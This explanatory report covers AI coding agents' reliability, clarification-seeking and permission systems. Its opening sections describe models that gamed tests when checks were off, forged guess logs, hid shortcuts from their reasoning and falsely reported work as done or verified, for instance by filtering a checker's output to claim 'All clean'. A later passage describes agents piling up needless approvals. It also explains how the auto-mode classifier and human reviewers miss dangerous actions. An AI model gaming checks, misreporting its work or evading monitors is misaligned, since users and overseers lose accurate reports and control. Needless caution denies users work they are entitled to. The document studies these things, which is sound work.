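The model's behaviour also depended on what it expected someone to check. One task was to draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart's colours and then marked the work as ready. In one of these runs, it had noted several times that the automatic tests for appearance were switched off. When the researchers reran that run from just before the decision and added a notice that the tests were back on, the cheating stopped.

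Stronger checks can help, but a partial check may only change what the model falsifies. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number by guessing, but it often read the answer from a file instead. It did this much less often when told that a grader would review all its commands. When told that a grader would review only its log of guesses, it still cheated in 45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98 without this warning, and in 26 of those 45 it forged entries in the log.

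These rates are much higher than a user should expect on an ordinary task, because researchers designed the situations to provoke gaming. The rates also vary widely by model. Across 20 models, those that most often invented instructions for a nonexistent program also cheated most in the prime-number task. Claude Opus 4.5 was at the low end, and models from OpenAI and Google were mostly at the high end. METR also detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, so strong models can have the problem too.

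### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Developers can penalise shortcuts during training, but if the penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid it by no longer mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) give an example from a small training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

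Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts track their true number, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. Unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where grading did not include the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. Google does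 not penalise what its models write in their reasoning for the same reason.

A model's reasoning can be uninformative even without such a penalty. In one of the chart runs, DeepSeek had no measurement below 150 milliseconds because the test machine was overloaded. The researchers resampled the end of that run 100 times, and in 38 of the samples the model reported a benchmark result it had never obtained. Its reasoning contained no plan to deceive. A model's reasoning before a misleading report is often little more than a remark that it will now summarise its work.

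### Reports that the work is finished

Most users read only the closing message of a long turn. Yang and colleagues checked 435 of these messages from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). They found three or more in 57.

The researchers separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, usually after doing some real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the changes the user wanted were missing from the pull request. Another tried to fix a plugin that was hanging on startup and tested it with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but the plugin hung again as soon as the user tried it.

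In a third case, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line with the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". That line showed that the checker had run, but the filter would have removed any errors. The agent falsely claimed that an external check had passed, and a user who trusts tests more than models would be especially likely to believe it.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting it out typically took three more messages and about six minutes of the agent's time. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These figures cover only errors that users noticed.

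Claims of failure are much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports of completed work, but none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that its code worked or had been verified, although the final version had never run. When the task was to modify an existing agent, 13 of the 33 resulting agents misdescribed their own actions in at least one test. A user who has time to check only some reports should therefore start with reports of success.

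Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, they got an error because the database lacked a column. After the task with the hook, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B whether the work was fully complete and correct. In 92% of cases, its reasoning acknowledged that the work was not, but its answer to the user did so in only 33%.

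It is more useful to ask for evidence that someone can inspect, such as the unfiltered output of a named test run on the final version. For the billing date, the user could ask for the next twelve invoice dates for a customer first billed on 31 January. The user can read that list in a few seconds without knowing the code.

Giving the model an honest alternative also works. In the prime-number task, DeepSeek wrote in the wrong answer in 12.2% of runs when it could not edit the faulty test or contact anyone. The rate fell to 0.04% when it could correct the tests, and to 0.4% when it instead had a tool for asking the user a question.

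## When should an assistant stop and ask, and when does it?

A clarification request is a question an agent asks the user because something in the task is missing or ambiguous. In the prime-number task, DeepSeek almost entirely stopped cheating once it had a tool for making these requests. But questions take up the user's time and can delay the work, so an agent has to judge which ones are worth asking.

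### The cost of guessing

Suppose the agent working on the currency job doesn't know whether old invoices should keep their original exchange rates. If it guesses that they should, with a 30% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would take 40 minutes to fix, guessing adds an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes of work. A question that takes 5 minutes, including the interruption, is therefore worth asking.

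In general, an agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the loss from asking, or *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the loss from asking. The agent should therefore ask when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*, which in the example is 5/40, or 12.5%. If the guess is about the wording of a button, which takes a minute to change, a 5-minute question isn't worth asking however unsure the agent is. If a wrong guess would send faulty invoices to customers and take ten hours to put right, the question is worth asking once the chance of error exceeds about 0.8%.

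The rule assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent can't find it more easily. If a policy document in the project settles the matter, the agent should read that instead. Asking also has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts the interruption, the delay while the work waits, and the loss of trust if an agent asks too much. For example, a question at midnight may hold up the job until morning.

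An answer also loses value as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give an upper limit on what it is worth at time *t*:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0)(1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI is the value of the information, and *C* is the share of the work depending on the agent's guess that is already done. In the example, VOI(0) is 12 minutes. Once the agent has done 70% of this work, a wrong guess means redoing 28 of the 40 minutes, whatever the user replies. The answer can save only the remaining 12 minutes, and only in the 30% of cases where the guess was wrong, so it is worth at most 3.6 minutes, less than the 5 minutes the question takes. The break-even point is at 58% committed.

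Gulati and colleagues define *C* as a share of the actions so far, which would make it 100% if the first action depended on the missing fact. The bound makes more sense if *C* is a share of the whole job, as it is here. The bound also assumes that nobody can undo committed work. An agent can rewrite code, so a late answer may still rescue the result after some rework. That rework is well worth doing if wrong exchange rates would otherwise reach customers unnoticed.

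### Removing information on purpose

To find out whether asking helps, researchers need tasks that lack something and a user who can supply it. LHAW, from the company Scale AI, is a method for making such tasks out of complete ones. A language model first splits a request into separate pieces of information and assigns each piece to one of four types:

- goal: what the agent should deliver
- constraint: rules and thresholds, such as a budget
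- input: which file, database or tool to use
- context: background knowledge, such as who "the team" is

The model also rates how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1, and ranks the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). A program deletes one or two of them, and agents attempt the altered task several times. If every attempt fails, the missing information is "outcome-critical". If some attempts succeed but the results vary, the task is "divergent". If the agents always succeed, the task is "benign", because they can work out what is missing. Some deletions leave a different but complete task. For example, a request to find users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users when the age limits are deleted. Another model screens out such cases.

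The result is 285 underspecified tasks. During a test, a simulated user answers questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgment.

Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, within three attempts when it could not ask questions, and on 78% when it could. A task was included only if Opus had completed it in its original form. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet asked fewer questions, gaining 0.17 points per question compared with GPT-5.2's 0.07.

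Restraint in asking worked less well on software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption. Deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier for the agents to notice.

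An agent's estimate of how much a question will burden the user also depends on its instructions. When the system prompt told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was in a live session, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. When the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. Asking raised the average progress score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, which may or may not be a good use of the user's time. The agent did at least ask less when interruptions were less welcome, as the decision rule requires.

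### When the answer arrives

Gulati and colleagues took 84 of these underspecified tasks and varied when the agent received the missing information. They switched off the agent's tool for asking and inserted the answer as a user message, for example that the result should be a CSV file. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model typically needed with the full request. In comparison runs, the agent had the full request from the start or never received the missing information. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per benchmark, there were 6,048 runs.

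They expected missing goals to do damage quickly, because nearly every later step depends on the goal. They expected missing inputs to do damage more gradually, because only some steps use the data and an agent can often find the right file by looking around.

One task asked for an export in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis. The user wanted CSV, but without further information all three models produced JSON. When told early that the user wanted CSV, an agent wrote it from the start. When told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When told at the 90% mark, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

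The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. TheAgentCompany simulates office work.

| Benchmark and missing information | Full request | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
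| TheAgentCompany, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should confirm the goal within about the first tenth of its work and ask about inputs within the first half. The first row supports the advice on goals, though it covers only 18 task-model pairs. The advice on inputs has much weaker support. On MCP-Atlas, agents succeeded in 36% of cases when they got an answer at the halfway point and 33% when they got none, a difference of about one pair out of 28.

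The other two benchmarks don't show this pattern. On TheAgentCompany, timing made little difference, partly because the tasks were so hard that agents usually failed even with the full request. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about a goal, input or constraint was still better than no answer when it came 90% of the way through. This contradicts the abstract, where Gulati and colleagues write that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. In the few cells on any benchmark where a late answer did leave agents worse off, the difference was about three pairs at most.

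Late answers may do better on software issues because an agent can revise code without starting again. A few of the software tasks also took only one action when the agent had the full request, so all five answers arrived at the same moment and none was really late. The benefit of an answer was statistically reliable only for outcome-critical tasks with a missing goal or constraint, and only when the answer came in the first 30% of the work.

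In 300 further sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could choose whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, typically halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to use the question tool.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in about half of these tasks, and Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". That rate isn't obviously excessive, because every task lacked something. More questions did not bring more success. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Sonnet completed 11%. The sessions covered only seven underlying tasks, and all three models are now about a year old.

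### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can't ask early about something it hasn't noticed. In LHAW's tasks, the request leaves out something the agent needs, but often the problem appears only when the agent looks at the project. The instructions for the currency job look complete until the agent finds that some old invoices have no date, so it can't tell which exchange rate applied.

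*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such discoveries. Half are software issues, and half ask for an SQL database query. Human experts planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. The agent has a tool for asking a human, played by another model. That model gives the answer if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

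Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it had only the text of the database tasks, and 61% when it could also inspect the database and run queries. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know. This is consistent with the finding that questions about goals need early answers, because the agent can explore without committing to anything. In the currency job, the agent could read the invoice data first, then ask its questions before editing any code.

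A user can request a survey like this directly. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* includes a sample prompt for a "blind spot pass" over an unfamiliar part of a codebase, to raise issues the user doesn't know to ask about.

The benchmark penalizes agents for asking too little and for asking too much. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a blocker. Ask-F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that uncovers four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

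The table shows success within three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with the agent deciding what to ask.

| Model | SQL, information supplied | SQL, agent must ask | SQL recall | Software, information supplied | Software, agent must ask | Software recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
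| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

Success falls so far because an agent must resolve every blocker to complete a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it asks about all four only 14% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of asking about all four in at least one attempt, which is close to Opus's result on the SQL tasks. The benchmark is also harsher than ordinary work because Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or look up, whereas many real gaps have an obvious default.

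The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected missing information and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked broad questions on the SQL tasks, and only 36% of them targeted a blocker. Opus often recognized the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family. LHAW casts some doubt on that, because GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model on all three of its benchmarks. The model version, the prompt and how visible the gap is may all matter.

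Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with a score of about 80, and GPT-6 Astra has about 65. Scale Labs explains that the leaderboard reports both task success and Ask-F1 because an agent can ask good questions and still fail to use the answers. On either measure, both scores are higher than those of every model in the April paper.

Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve this judgment. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and penalizing it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A further reward at the end of each task depended on the share of blockers the model had uncovered. The training in effect teaches the model a threshold for asking. Even without the final reward, a question would be worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of hitting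 a blocker, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. The model's recall, precision and task success all rose on new tasks. Training on SQL also improved its questions about software, and vice versa.

### Getting agents to ask better questions

The wording and order of questions matter as well as their number. *ClarEval* (2026) includes a task in which the user wants a program to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

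The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask when something is unclear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried this in their work on Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of software issues with missing details. According to *CONTRA* (2026), such direct prompting often misses necessary questions because it leaves the decision to the model. CONTRA's method collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the code. This follows from the decision rule, since an answer that doesn't change the code can't prevent rework. With a limit of five questions per task, the method balanced precision and recall better than direct prompting and two other methods did, on agents built with four different models. It also outperformed Claude Code and OpenHands in a test with the same underlying model.

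Another approach is to have a separate agent decide when to ask. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed information from software issues and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on them in OpenHands. A standard single agent resolved 61.2% of the issues. When one agent looked for missing information and another wrote the code, the rate rose to 69.4%. The pair asked few questions about simple issues and more about complex ones. An agent busy writing code may struggle to notice missing information, just as it struggles to notice its own mistakes, though this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

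A single agent can also make the judgment explicitly. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt tells the agent to rate how uncertain the request is before each action. A score of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score is above a set threshold, the agent must ask. It rates its confidence in the action separately, because an agent can be sure how to convert a currency and still not know which rate the user wants. This separation improved clarification on several benchmarks, according to the paper. However, a fixed threshold ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. Under the decision rule, the threshold would be much lower for an action that emails customers than for one that renames a button.

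Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, consider which values each setting in a tool call could take. They use the expected value of an answer to choose the next question and to decide when to stop asking.

Training can teach a model such a rule without a special prompt. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), an early example, fine-tuned a coding model on problems that required clarification. The model asked good questions in 52% of cases, more than twice the rate of the comparison models.

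Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, which they call a clarifier, to watch another agent's tool calls and step in with a question when needed. Its reward measures how much the user's answer teaches it:

*R* = [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)] / *L*

Here *G* is the text of the user's true goal, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* and *A* are the question and its answer, *L* is the length of *G* in tokens, and *P* is the probability the clarifier assigns to the goal. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Staying silent earns zero, so an uninformative question has no advantage over no question. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had volunteered more,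 vague questions would also have earned a reward.

Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier on simulated customer requests to a shop and an airline. Without a clarifier, the agent completed only 15.4% of the tasks on average. An untrained clarifier stepped in 4.2 times per task, and success fell to 14.9%. After training, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. Success fell to 13.2% when the training reward was instead a model judge's rating of each question, so questions that look good don't necessarily help. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised success by a modest 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps per task.

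### When Claude Code stops

Benchmarks use simulated users who always know the answer and never tire of questions. The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covered about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did.

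Anthropic uses the phrase "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons in the study. In the body, it reports that Claude asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the summary, which is reproduced on the website of CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, it reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asks questions more than twice as often as users interrupt it. These can both be true, but only the first shows that Claude asks more often as work gets harder. Users interrupted about 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience.

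Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for which it had stopped. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations from the currency job.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | "Should I store the rate with each invoice or look it up each time?" |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | "What do you see when you open the PDF?" |
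| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | "Which currencies do you need?" |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | "I need a key for the exchange-rate service." |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | "Shall I convert the existing invoices now?" |

Only about one stop in eight concerned a vague or incomplete request, the situation most of the benchmarks imitate. Stops to offer the user a choice were far more common. Some of those choices may depend on a preference only the user has, and others may be technical decisions the agent could have made itself, but the categories don't distinguish between them.

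Anthropic takes the rise in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as the planning mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would probably ask more questions about them. The study doesn't compare outcomes after Claude asked with outcomes when it guessed in similar situations, which would be a better test.

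The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, Claude could presumably have asked for the information before making a mistake. The study covers one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

### Questions the user didn't need

Each unnecessary question takes little time, but the time adds up. If an agent asks 20 questions that take 5 minutes each, and each addresses a 2% risk of 40 minutes' rework, the questions take 100 minutes and save an average of 16.

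In LHAW's tests, a model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common fault across all models was a poorly formed question, usually one that combined several questions. If the user answers only one of them, the agent has to guess the rest or interrupt again.

Requests for approval can be unnecessary too, as when Fable 5.1 asks whether to apply a fix that the user has already requested. Anthropic suggests telling the model to make routine decisions itself and check in only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then state its assumption and continue. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, the model should instead deliver the finished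 parts and end the turn with the question.

This order leaves less work waiting for the reply. In the currency job, the agent could finish the invoice form overnight and have its question about old exchange rates ready in the morning. The order helps much less when the agent doesn't know the goal, since nearly all the work may depend on it. An agent that doesn't know which currencies the user needs should ask before it starts. Anthropic's suggested instruction for unattended runs can discourage such questions.

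Excessive caution remains a problem with newer models. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 has a section, "Keep caution from piling up", for developers whose agents "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work". Its recommendations include removing lines from the system prompt and from the notes and rules that agents carry with them. Such notes could easily make an agent more cautious over time. For example, after one bad edit to the invoice numbering, an agent might write "always check with the user before changing invoices" in a project file. It would read that line in every later session, and might stop for permission when asked to correct a spelling mistake on the invoice form.

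## Who approves an agent's actions when there are too many to read?

An agent requests clarification only if the model detects a need for it, whereas permission prompts come from the harness, which blocks an action until the user allows or refuses it. A person can prevent more if they see the work earlier.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When | What the person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
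| Chat | The whole reply | Before it has any effect | Everything |
| Step-by-step approval | Each command or edit | Just before it runs | That action and all later ones |
| Auto-approve | A running list of actions, or only the closing message | During the work or after it | Only the actions that have not run yet |

If the agent on the currency job needs approval for each of 200 commands and edits, the user has a chance to stop a mistake, such as a command that rewrites the old invoices. But the user is also interrupted 200 times, and the harmful command may look much like the others.

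### Prompts, allowlists, sandboxes and reviewers

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An allowlist reduces these prompts by naming actions that can run without approval. A rule can be as narrow as allowing `npm test`, but one that allows every command beginning with `python` covers any program the agent writes in Python, which is close to allowing everything.

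OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers. The sandbox limits what a command can do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the internet. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval, for instance before an action that goes outside the sandbox. OpenAI makes the sandbox compulsory for its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company's network rules allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar domains.

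A sandbox avoids reviewer fatigue, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. It also can't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, so an agent that can edit invoices can also renumber them.

A second model can, at least in principle, make that distinction by comparing each proposed action with the user's request. Unlike a sandbox, it can also misjudge. Claude Code's planning mode also reduces the number of approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, the company introduced it because users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts.

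Products combine these methods. Claude Code has six permission modes, ranging from one that blocks any action not approved in advance to one that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic recommends that last mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines.

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A careful reader would also accept most of these commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

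To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

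Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have affected them. Someone working on their own invoices has more reason to read the prompts and knows more about what the agent should leave alone. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat routine prompts than of how well an attentive owner could review them.

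Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered an entire programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command starting with `python`. Without an automated reviewer, these users' agents would often act with no review.

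### Do experienced users supervise less?

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently but not necessarily less. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

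The figures are also compatible with less supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate, because the study counts interruptions per turn. A user whose turns last twice as long could interrupt more of them without watching any more closely.

The averages also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. If 40% of turns ran on auto-approve with no interruptions, and users interrupted 15% of the rest, the overall interruption rate would still be 9%.

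Users' reasons for interrupting Claude only modestly support Anthropic's interpretation. The most common reason was to supply context or corrections, followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action.

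Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could mean that staff supervised Claude less or that Claude improved and needed less correction, and the number of interventions alone isn't enough to tell which.

On Anthropic's API, which other developers use to build agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

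The study shows that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, but not that they supervise them as much as before. The paid testers caught few of the dangerous commands, so giving up approval prompts may reduce protection only slightly. Testing whether watching and interrupting works any better would require planting the same kind of command in sessions that people only watch.

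### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Who checks them | Example from the currency job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching, and whatever the user's narrow allow rules cover | Nobody | Reading `invoices.js` |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | Nobody beforehand, but the user can review the changes through version control | Changing the PDF layout |
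| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent | A classifier, which is a separate model | Converting the stored invoices |

When auto mode starts, the harness suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for `python`. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. An action runs if this verdict allows it; otherwise, the classifier processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives a verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage handles only a few.

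The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't sway the verdict. It also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but exceed what the user authorised. When given only the tool calls, the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

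More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending private data elsewhere and weakening security. The classifier treats actions the user asked for as authorised and actions the agent chose itself as unauthorised. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to fix it.

Delegation needs a separate check because the lead agent's instructions look to a subagent like a user's request, so a task the user never wanted would seem fully authorised. The classifier checks the task when the lead agent hands it over. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did and can attach a warning to the result.

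When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. This does not normally interrupt the user. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the process if there is no user interface.

### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

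Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The expected results are:

| Check | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| First stage only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

The second stage removes about 800 false blocks but lets through one additional dangerous action. With both stages, the classifier makes about 48 blocks, of which 8, or one in six, are correct. That accuracy would be poor if every block interrupted the user, but after a false block the agent usually only has to try again.

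The limits on repeated blocks also keep most false alarms away from the user. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. But an agent that needs a particular command may try several versions, and the classifier may refuse them all. A run of blocks therefore often comes from a single conflict between the agent and the classifier, which makes it a sensible time to involve a person.

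In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some work may not cover deleting its history. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who were skipping all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully.

Auto mode has since become the default starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code in recent versions of Claude Code, though users and organisations can choose another. It became the default on individual and team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. When auto mode launched as a research preview, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running it in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's documentation did not require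 isolation and described a sandbox as additional protection.

The classifier is also now designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. It now checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent uploads anything to it. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it for two weeks and Anthropic made further changes. The August announcement gives no new rate for real overeager actions.

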